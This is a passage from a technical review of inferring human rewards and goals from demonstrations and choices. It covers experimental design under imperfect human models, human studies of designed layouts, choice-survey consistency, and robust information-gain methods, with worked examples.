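Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a designer who knows neither the person's reward nor how the person plans. They write that observing the person in enough environments doesn't remove the resulting ambiguity, as it would the ordinary ambiguity in IRL.

In the Boltzmann formula, behaviour depends on β multiplied by the reward, so changing the sign of both leaves every probability the same. Someone who wants the red square and usually chooses well therefore behaves like someone who wants to avoid it and usually chooses badly. This is true in every layout, so no choice of environment can distinguish them. The same behaviour could also come from someone who wants nothing in particular and follows a complicated set of habits. The theorems in which two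 environments determine the reward rule out these alternatives by assuming that the designer already knows the demonstrator model.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a reasonable preference for simpler explanations doesn't distinguish the true combination of reward and planning from others that would lead to very bad decisions. In the Boltzmann example, the false explanation differs from the true one by only two minus signs.

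*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a companion post to *Occam's razor*, compares the problem to a choice between two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data can change the relative probability of the theories, but this doesn't matter, because either can be used for prediction. It matters a great deal for rewards, because a robot that adopts the wrong explanation of the person at the fork will keep them away from what they want, even though both explanations predict the same turns.

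Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the designer needs normative assumptions (assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake), which observation alone cannot supply. Few people would dispute the assumption that β is zero or more, but others are more open to doubt. For example, treating a wait at a blocked corridor as a mistake assumes that the person doesn't enjoy waiting. Assigning the person a goal lets the designer observe mistakes more directly, provided that the person really pursues that goal and makes the same mistakes when pursuing their own goals.

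A person's mistakes may also change during the sessions. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, earlier studies that allowed for people's uncertainty or learned their suboptimality all assumed that behaviour stays fixed. A beginner's behaviour changes, so a model of the mistakes in their first few runs may be wrong by the tenth.

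## What happened when people acted in designed environments or answered designed questions

Most of the demonstrators so far have been programs, but two studies put people into layouts that an algorithm had designed to reveal their goals. Both studies assigned the goals, so the researchers could check every inference against the truth, but they could not check whether people act the same way when pursuing their own goals. Designers of choice surveys have studied a similar trade-off for longer. They work with people's own preferences and have no correct answers to check against, so they assess how precise and consistent the results are.

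### Inferring a rule from the order of visits

Sobti, Shome and Kavraki (2023), in *Efficient Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Human Demonstrations using Experiment Design*, inferred rules instead of reward functions. Each rule specifies what a demonstration must include, what it must avoid and which steps must come before others. For an apple pie, the milk might have to go in before the flour and the apples, and salt might be forbidden. The cook can add the flour and the apples in either order, but a robot won't learn this from someone who always adds the flour first.

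Repetition makes the problem worse. A stricter rule permits fewer runs, so each permitted run is more probable under it. The inference method, which Sobti and colleagues took from earlier work, doubles the probability of a permitted run for every additional constraint. Suppose a person may visit four coloured diamonds in any order and always goes red, blue, green, yellow. A rule that requires this order has three more constraints than a rule that allows any order, so each run multiplies the odds of the stricter rule by 8, and ten runs by about a billion. The habit misleads the designer as much as a systematic error would, even though the person has made no mistake.

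A layout that makes the usual order inconvenient can break the habit. Scoring every layout is out of the question, since six objects on a screen divided into 64 cells allow more than 50 billion arrangements. Sobti and colleagues instead assume that people take the shortest route that keeps the rule. They use an optimal planner, a program that finds such routes, to build a layout around the run they would like to see:

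1. Use random layouts until it is fairly clear which objects the person has to visit and which they have to avoid.
2. Take the ordering constraints that the runs so far support most strongly and reverse them one by one, usually until the next reversal would contradict an earlier one. Pick an order of goals that fits the reversed constraints.
3. Place the obstacles, the starting point and the last goal at random, and let the planner find the shortest route between start and goal.
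4. Place the other goals along that route in the chosen order, and shift everything slightly at random.

If a new layout changes the order of the goals along the shortest route, a participant who is free to choose will probably collect them in the new order, which weakens the case for the stricter rule. A participant who has to follow a rule must take a longer route to keep it. In one example, a participant had visited red before blue, so the next layout put green, blue and red in that order along the shortest route. The participant still went to red before blue, which made it more likely that they were following a rule.

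In the human study, 20 university students who knew little about robotics used a keyboard to steer a marker around a flat screen with four diamonds to visit and two maroon rectangles to avoid. The students were in four groups of five, and each group received a different rule, written in plain language. Every student gave ten demonstrations in one unchanged layout, ten in random layouts and ten in designed layouts, for a total of 600 across all students. The order of the three sets was random. After each demonstration, Sobti and colleagues compared the runs that the inferred rule permitted with those that the true rule permitted.

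| Rule for the order of visits | Orders that keep it, out of 24 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, green, yellow | 1 | All three kinds of layout did well |
| Any order | 24 | The unchanged layout led to too strict a rule, random layouts did much better, and designed layouts did best |
| Blue before green | 12 | The unchanged layout never led to the rule, random layouts made slow progress, and designed layouts led to it within ten demonstrations |
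| Blue before green and before yellow | 8 | Designed layouts did best again |

The first rule lets people demonstrate only one order, so the layout hardly matters. Choosing the layout helped when the rule left people some freedom, because they tended to repeat themselves.

The random and designed layouts were equally new to the students, so the difference in results comes from where the goals lay rather than from practice. Students practised most on the unchanged layout, which they saw ten times in a row, and it led to the worst estimates. Practice couldn't help there because repetition, rather than clumsiness, caused the problem.

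Some students broke the rule by mistake, and a designed layout probably makes this more likely. If blue has to come before green, the layout that tests this constraint puts green in front of blue on the shortest route. This placement makes the layout informative, but it also means the student has to steer around the green diamond, and touching it counts as a visit. The inference method treats a run that breaks a rule as almost impossible under that rule, so one mistake is strong evidence against the true rule. These mistakes also bias the method towards concluding that the order doesn't matter.

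Sobti and colleagues report that rule-breaking runs made the estimates fluctuate, but they don't say how many there were. They found that the designed layouts still gave more accurate results than the other two kinds, so in this task the errors cancelled only part of the gain from design.

Five people per rule is too few to establish how large the advantage is. The task also suited the method, because the students could see every object and a short route is easy to find by eye on a nearly empty screen. Sobti and colleagues conclude that people are close to optimal in tasks like this one, and say the method stays efficient only as long as a planner is a good model of the person. The inference also required little precision, because it used only which objects the person touched and in what order. A wobbly path mattered only if it touched an object it shouldn't have.

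### Designing for the moves people really make

Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, used every move a person made to work out as early as possible which of two squares the person was heading for. They looked for layouts with low worst-case distinctiveness, which is the most steps someone can take before their goal becomes clear. Most earlier work on this measure assumed that agents act optimally or deviate a few times. Kasumba and colleagues believe theirs was the first study to test such designs on people.

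The researchers first collected ordinary behaviour by recruiting 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play 15 games each. In each game, the worker walked to an assigned goal on a grid of 36 squares, some of them blocked. The researchers trained a small neural network on the moves of 160 workers, used 20 more workers to adjust it, and tested it on the remaining 20. The network predicted 84.2% of the moves in the test group, compared with 71.3% for a model that always takes a shortest path.

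Kasumba and colleagues take the gap as clear evidence that people deviate from optimal behaviour. But people may have moved optimally more than 71% of the time, because a model can fail to predict a move that is just as good as the one it predicted. On an open grid, a goal five squares to the right and three down has 56 shortest paths, and at most points along the way two moves are equally good. If someone never made a mistake but half of their moves were ties like this, a model that broke the ties at random would predict only 75% of their moves. Part of what the network learned may therefore be harmless habits, such as going straight for as long as possible.

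Habits that add no steps still matter for design. Suppose one goal is in the top right corner, the other is in the bottom right, and the person starts halfway down the left side. A planner might turn up or down at once. A person who likes to walk straight across first would not reveal which goal they were heading for until the last column. A designer who knew about the habit could block the middle row.

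Kasumba and colleagues simulated the network's moves in many random grids and recorded how long the goal stayed hidden in each. They trained a second network to predict this time from the layout alone. Starting from a given grid, their program then blocked or unblocked whichever square the second network predicted would shorten this time most, and repeated this until no further change helped. Because both networks are approximate, the search could easily settle on layouts where one of them is wrong, for the same reason that the highest of 100 noisy scores is usually too high. Only a test with people could show whether this had happened.

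For that test, the researchers generated 30 random layouts and recruited a second group of 200 workers, whom they divided at random among four treatments:

- the original layouts, unchanged
- layouts improved by a greedy search, which made the best single change at each step according to the learned model
- layouts from the new method, designed for someone who takes a shortest path
- layouts from the new method, designed for the learned model of human behaviour

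The program could make up to 20 changes to each grid of 36 squares. Each worker walked through all 30 layouts of one treatment, with one of the two goals assigned at random each time. The other goal appeared as a blocked square, so workers did not know which alternative an observer would be considering. The last two treatments used the same search, so comparing them shows what a better demonstrator model adds.

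The researchers first counted the moves shared by each pair of workers who had different goals in the same layout. In both sets of layouts from the new method, about a quarter of the pairs had no moves in common, so even the first move revealed the goal. Overlap was generally lowest in the layouts designed for the learned model. The researchers then had a Bayesian program guess the goal from the first part of each run, and its guesses were also most accurate in those layouts.

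The first measure is the stronger evidence because it compares people's moves directly. The second relies on a program's guesses about workers' goals, which it made using the same learned model that had shaped the layouts. The researchers knew every worker's goal, so the measured accuracy is real, but a designer who interpreted the moves with a different model might gain less. An observer who assumed that people take the shortest path might even do better in the layouts designed on that assumption, but the experiment didn't test this.

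The 2024 paper shows both comparisons as graphs without giving the numerical differences, so the results support the direction of the effect better than its size. About 50 people saw each set of layouts. Their runs formed nearly 19,000 pairs per set, but the pairs overlap heavily and provide much less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. Kasumba and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion in their 2025 revision, *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning*.

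Sobti and colleagues succeeded with a planner that does not model human habits, while Kasumba and colleagues did better by learning those habits. The difference may come from how much of the behaviour each method uses. A method that uses only the order of visits needs a model that correctly predicts a few events per run, whereas one that uses every step also needs the model to predict how people choose between equally good routes. A designer with a crude model of the demonstrator could therefore record only the events that the model predicts well, though this would discard some information.

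Both tasks were easy to understand because participants saw the whole layout and the controls did what they expected. Lunar Lander players, by contrast, had to allow for gravity. Kasumba and colleagues also assume that behaviour stays the same over time, which let them apply a model learned from one group to another. That assumption is more likely to hold for walking on a small grid than for a task that takes practice.

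### Efficiency and consistency in choice surveys

In a discrete choice experiment, people repeatedly choose between options such as two pizzas with different prices, toppings and delivery times. The analyst infers from these choices how much weight people give each feature. The standard model adds up the weighted features of each option, adds random noise of size σ, and assumes people pick the option with the highest total. This is the same as the Boltzmann-rational model with a reliability of 1/σ.

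Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues (2016), in *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments*, explain how analysts decide which options to put side by side. The analyst guesses the weights, uses them to predict how people will choose, and calculates the standard errors that those choices would produce. A survey has high statistical efficiency if the expected standard errors are small for a given number of answers. Like expected information gain, efficiency depends on a model of the person. If the guessed weights are wrong, a design that was optimal for them can quickly lose its advantage.

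Response consistency is how closely a person's answers follow a single set of weights. A larger σ means less consistent answers. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, researchers studying survey design have almost always assumed that the choice of questions affects only the precision of the estimates, not how people respond.

An invented example shows how much could go wrong. Suppose two pizzas differ in delivery time by x minutes, and the analyst knows how people weigh price but not how they weigh speed. One answer then provides information of

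x² · p(1 − p) / σ²

about the weight on speed, where p is the probability that the person picks the faster pizza. If the faster pizza is also cheap and 90% of people would pick it, p(1 − p) is 0.09. If it costs just enough extra to split people evenly, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so one answer is worth about 2.8 answers to the easy question. But people may find an even trade-off harder to judge. If σ² doubles in the hard question, each answer is worth only 1.4 easy ones, and if σ² is 2.8 times as large, the advantage disappears.

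### What efficient questions cost

*Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Louviere, Islam and colleagues, 2008) examined 44 experiments on choosing pizzas and holidays, which varied the number of features and how much the options differed. People answered less consistently as the designs became more efficient, whatever the number of features. The relationship remained statistically significant when the analysis allowed for differences in people's preferences, which could otherwise be mistaken for noise.

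Efficient questions therefore yield less precision than calculated. They may still yield more than ordinary questions, because a survey can produce more precise estimates even if people answer it less consistently. A 2011 study by Bliemer and Rose, which Ribeiro and colleagues describe, compared efficient designs with orthogonal ones, which vary the features independently of one another. The efficient designs had lower standard errors. Standard errors calculated from people's real answers already include extra noise, so in this case the noise didn't cancel the gain. Bliemer and Rose suspected that efficient designs do produce more noise, since orthogonal designs contain more questions in which one option is plainly better, but they didn't prove it.

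Extra noise matters less if it affects all the weights equally, because it then only rescales them, as a wrong β rescales a reward, and leaves their ratios unchanged. Analysts often want these ratios. For example, the ratio of the weight on speed to the weight on price gives the amount people will pay for faster delivery. An experiment by Viney, Savage and Louviere in 2005 fits this pattern. Ribeiro and colleagues report that it compared an orthogonal design, a random design, and one that asked people to choose between options of roughly equal value. The estimated weights did not depend on the design, but people answered the evenly balanced questions more randomly.

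Other studies found that the estimated preferences changed as well. According to Ribeiro and colleagues' summary, *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods* (DeShazo and Fermo, 2002) found that noise first fell and then rose as the number of options in a question increased. People's apparent willingness to pay also changed significantly with how the options' features were correlated. *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?* recommends five options per question and six questions per survey for the most consistent answers. It also found that changing these numbers could affect willingness to pay. The recommended numbers probably don't transfer even from one survey to another, since another study in Ribeiro and colleagues' review found no significant difference in noise between two options and three.

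Ribeiro and colleagues write that adding features almost always changes how people choose, and that with many features some people attend to only a few. In one of the studies they review, the number of features affected noise more than any other aspect of the design, and the number of questions affected it least. This suggests that ten simple mazes may give more trustworthy evidence than two complicated ones, although none of these studies tested mazes.

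People cope with difficult questions in two ways that would systematically mislead a designer. They choose the status quo more often as the alternatives become more complex, which an analyst might mistake for satisfaction with the way things are. Some also choose on a single feature, for example by always taking the cheapest option. Louviere reported in 2011 that substantial numbers of respondents did this, and in 2013 that it seemed to be associated with efficient designs in general. Respondents who always take the cheapest option may care only about price, or they may have found the questions too much trouble, and their answers look the same in either case.

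### When consistent answers are misleading

Someone who always picks the cheapest option is perfectly consistent, so consistency is a poor measure of how well a survey captures what people want. It also depends on how many chances a survey gives people to contradict themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with four products that differ in two features. They count a person as perfectly consistent if some set of weights explains every answer without any noise. When the survey compares only four of the six possible pairs, half of all possible sequences of answers pass this test. When it compares all six pairs, only one in eight passes. Simulated respondents with different amounts of noise passed at these rates:

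| Noise (σ) | Four pairs | All six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 55% |
| 1 | 67% | 27% |
| 10 | 51% | 13% |

With four pairs, someone who answers almost at random still has an even chance of looking perfectly consistent. Someone who acts almost at random can also look perfectly consistent if all the demonstrations take place in one corridor.

Ribeiro and colleagues then applied the test to surveys on carbon taxes, solar panels, flights and pizzas. They used 32 or 33 designs for each topic and assigned roughly 50 Australians to each. Fewer people were perfectly consistent when the survey had more questions, more options per question or more features. More people were perfectly consistent when the options in a question differed in more features. Under one family of efficient designs, fewer people were perfectly consistent in the carbon tax and solar panel surveys,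 but more were in the flight and pizza surveys.

Even random answers would look more consistent under some designs than under others. When Ribeiro and colleagues corrected for this, the differences between methods of generating questions were no longer significant, but the effects of the number of questions, options and features remained. This is weaker evidence that efficient designs generally make people's answers less consistent than the 44 experiments of Louviere and colleagues provide, but it does suggest that people respond to a survey's layout as well as to the products in it.

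People may answer better with practice during a survey. Sawtooth Software, a company that sells survey software, examined about 20 commercial data sets and found that people answered later questions faster and more consistently than earlier ones. Response time fell most between the first and second questions. People may have learned how to weigh the features, or they may have settled on a shortcut such as always choosing the cheapest option. They may also tire in long surveys, and the OECD notes that the amount of error may depend on whether learning or fatigue has the larger effect.

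### From one choice to a sequence of actions

Efficient surveys often ask people to choose between options that are almost equally good, because the point at which people switch from one option to the other shows how they trade features against each other. People also have the most trouble making these choices consistently. Designed environments don't always depend on such close choices. Sobti and colleagues put the goals directly on the person's route, and layouts with a low worst-case distinctiveness separate the routes to different goals from the first few steps. In both kinds of layout, the decision is easy for someone who knows which goal they want.

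The survey evidence is therefore most relevant to a designer who wants to know how much more a person values one thing than another. Amin and Singh's search with gambles is an extreme case, because each new gamble tends to be closer to the point where the person is indifferent. An analyst who assumes that all the answers are equally reliable will probably give the later ones too much weight.

People probably simplify in designed environments as they do in surveys, because they simplify when they have too many things to weigh up. A person in a maze with several goals, patches of lava and a time limit may attend only to the nearest goal, much as a survey respondent attends only to price.

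A mistake in a survey spoils only one answer, but a mistake in a maze also changes where the person stands when making the next decision. If a wrong turn leads through a door that locks behind them, everything they do afterwards may be a sensible response to a situation they never wanted to be in. If they can turn back, doing so is evidence about what they want. An early mistake will mislead an observer who has to guess the goal after three steps, as in goal recognition, even if it hardly matters to a designer who waits for the end of the run.

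Surveys also don't reproduce the misunderstandings that a new environment can cause. An efficient question shows the same features on the same screen as an inefficient one. It may be harder, but it isn't much less familiar and has no hidden rules. People who expect a blocked corridor to open, or who use reversed controls as if they were normal, make errors that have no counterpart in a choice between two pizzas. The drawback that Louviere and colleagues measured could therefore be smaller than the drawback of moving people into an unfamiliar environment. But a person in a maze sees the result of every move and can learn from it, whereas survey respondents usually get no feedback on their choices.

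In both fields, designers can easily misjudge what people find hard. *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* notes that researchers normally can't observe difficulty and use measures of complexity instead. Its survey asked people to rate the difficulty of each choice. Asking the same question after a run through a maze would take a few seconds and might show that a layout with few forks is harder than it looks.

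None of these studies varies informativeness and familiarity independently. Sobti and colleagues come closest, because their random and designed layouts were equally new, but they didn't let anyone practise in a designed layout before recording the runs. Kasumba and colleagues gave every treatment new layouts, and Louviere and colleagues varied efficiency but not experience. Separating the two would take at least four groups of participants with assigned goals, one for each combination of informative or uninformative layouts with or without prior practice. The results would show how much a lack of practice reduces accuracy, and whether the reduction is larger in informative layouts.

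## Choosing environments with an allowance for error

Nobody has yet measured how much a lack of practice increases people's errors in an informative environment, so designers have to choose environments with only a rough idea of the errors to expect. Robotics researchers faced a similar problem when choosing questions to ask people, because a question can seem informative in theory even though people can't answer it. In the work of Bıyık and colleagues, a robot shows a person two or more ways of doing a task and asks which is better. Their analysis also applies to environments if the person's choice of route is treated as the answer.

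### How a useless question can get the top score

Many robotics researchers chose questions by volume removal, which means picking the question that should rule out the most probability among the candidate rewards. With two possible answers, the score is

1 − P(first answer)² − P(second answer)²,

where each probability is an average over the candidates. The score is highest, at ½, when the two answers are equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question offering the same option twice always reaches this maximum, although the person can only answer it at random.

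In the two-route example, volume removal gives both the familiar and the designed environment a score of ½, because left and right are equally likely overall in each. But the information gain is 0.029 bits in the familiar environment and 0.714 bits in the designed one. A layout with two identical corridors would also score ½, even though its information gain would be zero.

Volume removal has often worked in practice, and Bıyık and colleagues think this is because the search for the best question usually gets stuck before reaching the useless one. The search can still end at a question close to the useless one. Suppose a robot has to learn what speed a person wants it to move at, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. It might ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, which most people would struggle to answer. Asking about 2 and 8 would split the candidate speeds just as evenly, and most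 people would know their answer.

Information gain separates these questions because it subtracts the person's own uncertainty about the answer from the designer's. For two identical options, both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the information gain is zero.

### Stopping when a question costs more than it is worth

Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, based on how long the question takes or how hard it is to interpret. The robot asks the question with the highest resulting score and stops when every score is negative. The designer has to express the penalty in bits, which means deciding how much information would justify a minute of someone's time.

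They prove that this is the best time to stop. The proof assumes diminishing returns. If the questions are fixed in advance, earlier answers can't make a later question more informative on average. That assumption is less secure when the next question depends on the last answer. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues keep the stopping rule in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), but they concede that information gain lacks the property needed for another guarantee in the 2019 paper, about how close choosing questions one at a time comes to the best possible sequence.

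The rule could end a study too early, as an invented example shows. Suppose each run carries a penalty of 0.4 bits, and people have one of two equally common habits. Two layouts are available, one suited to each habit. A layout fully reveals whether people with the matching habit have reward A or B, but people with the other habit turn at random. A designer who doesn't know a person's habit expects 0.19 bits from either layout, so the rule would end the study. But a trial that revealed the habit, with the same penalty, would let the designer pick the matching layout and gain a full bit, leaving 0.2 bits after both penalties.

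### Results with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods in four simulated tasks, including driving a car, tossing an object into a basket and reaching past an obstacle with a robot arm. They simulated 100 people with random rewards and chose from 500,000 possible questions. Information gain led to faster learning in all four tasks. It also led to fewer wrong answers from the simulated people, particularly to early questions. Adding an "About equal" option reduced wrong answers under both methods.

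Fifteen people then answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 about a real robot arm. For each task, a participant answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported less often that they couldn't tell the options in these questions apart, and this difference was significant in driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005) but not with the real arm. At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants watched the behaviour that each method had led to and significantly preferred the behaviour from information gain (p < 0.05).

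But volume removal is a weak baseline. In the simulations, questions chosen by information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than questions picked at random. The researchers also asked participants to rank the task's features beforehand, to encourage consistent answers, which may have made the questions easier than they would be in ordinary use.

In another experiment in the 2020 paper, 15 people practised steering the robot arm from a keyboard. Each then trained the robot once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration followed by 15 questions. Many struggled to steer the arm. In several cases the robot trained only on demonstrations didn't try to reach the goal, because the inferred reward gave too much weight to avoiding an obstacle, which was closer to the robot in one of the test layouts. Participants preferred the robot that had also asked questions (p < 0.05),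 although they didn't find it significantly easier to train (p = 0.297). The study can't separate the effect of clumsy steering from that of demonstrating in only one layout, but it suggests that when people find an environment hard to act in, a designer could ask them to judge behaviour there instead.

### Difficulty that the demonstrator model leaves out

Information gain accounts for a question's difficulty only if the demonstrator model predicts that people will find the question hard. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of this model limits their method, and they hope to adapt the model to each user.

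Under the Boltzmann-rational model, a choice is hard when the options are close in value. This works fairly well for comparing two videos of a robot, because a person can watch both before deciding. In a maze, the right passage may be worth far more than the wrong one but be much harder to find, and the model would then count the choice as easy.

In the two-route example, the person's own uncertainty is 0.286 bits in the designed environment and 0.971 bits in the familiar one, so by this measure the designed environment is easier, even though nobody has practised in it. Habit can make the measure even more misleading, because someone with reward B who always goes left out of habit has no uncertainty about which way to go but is wrong every time.

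### An environment between the two

The designer can also choose an environment between the familiar one and the most informative one. Suppose moving one wall creates such an environment, where the model predicts that a person goes left with probability 0.85 under reward A and 0.15 under reward B. The gain is 1 − h(0.85), or 0.390 bits, just over half of the designed environment's 0.714.

Now suppose people go left out of habit 10% of the time in the intermediate environment and 50% of the time in the designed one. If the designer knows these rates, the probability of a left turn in the intermediate environment is 0.865 under A and 0.235 under B, or 0.55 overall, and the gain is

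h(0.55) − ½[h(0.865) + h(0.235)] = 0.993 − ½(0.571 + 0.787) = 0.314 bits.

The designed environment yields 0.228 bits, so the ranking reverses. With these figures for the designed environment, the intermediate environment yields more bits until its own habit rate reaches about 25%.

If the designer ignores the habits, information gain no longer measures a run's value, because the designer will misread the result. The average reduction in log loss after one run is a better measure, and it can be negative.

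| | Familiar | Intermediate | Designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of going left, under A and under B | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Gain if the model is right (bits) | 0.029 | 0.390 | 0.714 |
| Habit of going left | already included | 10% | 50% |
| Gain if the designer knows the habit (bits) | 0.029 | 0.314 | 0.228 |
| Average reduction in log loss if the designer ignores the habit (bits) | 0.029 | 0.303 | −0.242 |
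| Expected odds after ten runs if the designer ignores the habit and the person has reward B | 2.25 to 1 for B | about 9,800 to 1 for B | 4.4 to 1 for A |

Ignoring the habit does almost no harm in the intermediate environment. A person with reward B still goes right 76.5% of the time, so the evidence points to B. In the designed environment, the same person goes left 52.5% of the time, so the evidence wrongly points to A.

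The intermediate environment is safer than the designed one only because the habit is weaker there. If the habit were equally strong in both, the intermediate environment would be slightly more dangerous, because inference that ignores the habit starts to favour the wrong reward at a habit rate of 41%, compared with 47% in the designed environment. Choosing a less informative layout does not by itself protect against this error.

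### Four ways to allow for unfamiliarity

In the table, I(E, M) is the information gain in environment E if people behave as model M predicts, and H is uncertainty in bits, as before.

| Rule | What to maximise | What the designer needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate error rates | I(E, M), with the error rate in M fitted to E | Runs in each environment where the designer knows the person's goal | Too few runs, or an error of a different kind |
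| Averaging over models | H(o) − average over rewards of H(o given R), with every probability averaged over the models | A list of models and how likely each is | The true model is not on the list |
| Worst plausible model | The lowest I(E, M) among the plausible models | A range of models, without probabilities | One extreme model rules out every new environment |
| Distance limit | I(E, M), among environments within distance D of a practised one | A record of what people have practised, and a measure of distance | A small change causes large errors |

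The figures for known habits in the three-environment comparison are based on **separate error rates**, with each environment having its own habit rate. For random slips, each environment would have its own β instead.

Even when the designer assumes the right type of error, a few trials may not be enough to rank the environments correctly. Suppose the designer knows the intermediate environment's habit rate exactly and estimates the designed environment's habit rate from 20 trials in which people pursue reward B. About 9% of the time, people will by chance turn left seven times or fewer, instead of the expected ten or eleven. The designer would then estimate the habit rate at 32% or less and wrongly rank the designed environment first. Testing 100 layouts 20 times each would also take 2,000 trials, so this rule suits a shortlist.

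**Averaging over models** is useful when the designer can't tell which way people will err. Suppose the habits are as strong as before but are equally likely to favour left or right. Averaged over both directions, the chance of going left in the designed environment is 0.725 under A and 0.275 under B. The information gain is then 0.151 bits, compared with 0.309 bits in the intermediate environment.

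The choice of environment depends on the designer counting only information about the reward. A run in the designed environment yields 0.417 bits about the reward and the habit together, compared with 0.321 in the intermediate one. A designer who counted both would therefore choose the designed environment, where nearly two thirds of the information would be about the habit. That information can still be useful later if it helps interpret further runs. But in the designed environment, someone with reward A and a rightward habit goes left 47.5% of the time, and someone with reward B and a leftward habit does so 52.5% of the time, so it would take about 600 runs there to reach expected odds of 20 to 1 between them.

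Bıyık and colleagues derive a version of this rule for unknown features of the person, such as the smallest difference the person notices. They calculate the reward information for each possible value as if the designer knew that value, then take the average. In the designed environment this would give 0.228 bits, which is too high for a designer who never learns the direction of the habit. Because this version takes a lot of computation, they tested a faster one that also counts information about the person. With 100 simulated users whose thresholds were unknown, questions with an "About equal" option still led to faster learning than questions without it, though knowing the thresholds helped.

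**Choosing for the worst plausible model** requires only a range for the habit's strength. If the habit could be up to 20% in the intermediate environment and up to 70% in the designed one, the lowest gains are 0.254 and 0.123 bits, so the designer picks the intermediate environment. But if the designer can't rule out a 95% habit in either, both lowest gains fall below the familiar environment's 0.029 bits. The designer then chooses the familiar environment, however unlikely such a strong habit may be.

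Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, apply worst-case reasoning to uncertainty about how likely each candidate was to begin with. They illustrate it with two blood tests for a disease. Test A almost never misses the disease but gives a false alarm half the time, while test B is wrong about 18.4% of the time either way. If the patient has a 50% chance of being ill, both tests yield about 0.31 bits of information. Test A yields 0.28 bits if the chance is 40% and 0.32 if it is 60%, while test B yields 0.30 in both cases. A cautious doctor who thinks the chance is between 40% and 60% should therefore choose test B.

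More generally, they consider all starting probabilities within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence, ε, of the designer's own, and approximate the lowest gain among them by

max over λ > 0 of { −λε − λ ln E[exp(−D/λ)] }.

D measures, for each candidate, how far its predictions differ from the average prediction, and E averages over the candidates. When ε is zero, this is ordinary information gain. As ε grows, the candidates that the experiment would reveal least about get more weight. This takes little extra computation because ordinary information gain already requires the values of D.

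In a simulated preference experiment with ε = 0.2, the robust score favoured a different question than the ordinary score did. With two equally likely rewards, that ε would allow each one's probability to be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, which is a lot of doubt. Go and Isaac think designers will rarely be able to estimate the right ε in advance. They also treat the predictions for each candidate as certain, so their tests don't cover an unfamiliar environment where those predictions are the main worry. They give a formula that varies the predictions too and expect it to be more conservative, but they don't test it.

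**A distance limit** needs no estimate of error rates. The nearest thing to it in the studies of designed layouts is the budget that Kasumba and colleagues put on changes to a grid. Their program minimises

worst-case distinctiveness + λ × (number of changes − budget),

where a larger λ leads to fewer changes. In some simulations they gave blocking and unblocking squares separate budgets. They used the budget to keep modifications limited, not to keep layouts familiar, and 20 changes to a grid of 36 squares can leave little of the original.

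A fixed limit on the number of changes is easier to set than a penalty for each change. Suppose the intermediate environment is one change from the familiar one, and the designed environment is two. With a limit of one change, the designer chooses the intermediate environment. If the designer instead subtracts a penalty per change from the predicted gains, the intermediate environment scores highest only when the penalty is between 0.324 and 0.361 bits. The designed environment scores highest below that range, and the familiar one above it.

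The number of changes can also be a poor guide to difficulty. In Dubey and colleagues' experiment, a single change, reversing the arrow keys, added over a minute to a two-minute game. Moving every wall in a small, fully visible maze might add no time. A designer could instead count only changes to the rules and controls, or measure distance by how often the person's usual actions would now be wrong. No study here has tested whether either measure predicts people's errors.

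### Experimental design when the model is wrong

The best experiment for a given model can be a bad one if the model is wrong. Sloman and colleagues trace this result for linear models to Box and Draper's 1959 paper. Suppose, for example, that people's reluctance to cross a strip of lava grows with the square of its width, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the designer assumes that it grows in a straight line. If the designer were right, testing only the narrowest and widest strips would give the most precise line. But the line through those two points overestimates people's reluctance at every width in between, and its mean squared error is six times that of the best straight line. More data from those two widths won't help, because the line is correct at both.

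In simulations of this kind, Sloman and colleagues found that choosing experiments for their informativeness did more harm the worse the model fitted reality. With a linear model, earlier results do not affect which experiment looks best next, so the designer would choose the same experiments however badly the model fitted.

The harm disappeared when they raised the standard deviation of the assumed noise from 100 to 1,000. When they kept the original experiments and changed only the noise assumed in the analysis, the improvement was nearly identical, so almost all of it came from better interpretation of the results rather than a better choice of experiments. They also suggest adding exploratory trials, which here would mean running some sessions in environments that the model doesn't rate highly.

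More recently, researchers have tried to build caution into the choice of experiment as well as the analysis. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* describes one common approach, which replaces ordinary Bayesian updating in the information-gain formula with Gibbs posteriors. These weight each candidate by a chosen measure of how badly it fits the data. In the simplest version, the designer raises each likelihood to a power below 1. With a power of ½, a left turn in the designed environment would multiply the odds of A by 4.4 instead of 19. Like a lower β, this makes the designer less confident but doesn't correct for a one-sided habit.

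*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) covers two kinds of model error, outliers in the data and false assumptions about noise. Both could describe a beginner's slips, but a habit that steadily favours one reward is a harder case. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) criticises the use of Gibbs posteriors in the information-gain formula as ad hoc. It instead treats design and inference together as a max–min problem, in which the designer prepares for the worst case. Designers using either method still have to decide how wrong the model might be.

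### What caution costs when the model was right

Being cautious reduces how much we learn if there is in fact no habit. The next table shows the average reduction in log loss after one run, in bits, for four combinations of environment and interpretation. "Allowing for the habit" means assuming a rate of 50% in the designed environment and 10% in the intermediate one.

| Choice | The habits exist | There are no habits |
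|---|---|---|
| Designed environment, ignoring the habit | −0.24 | 0.71 |
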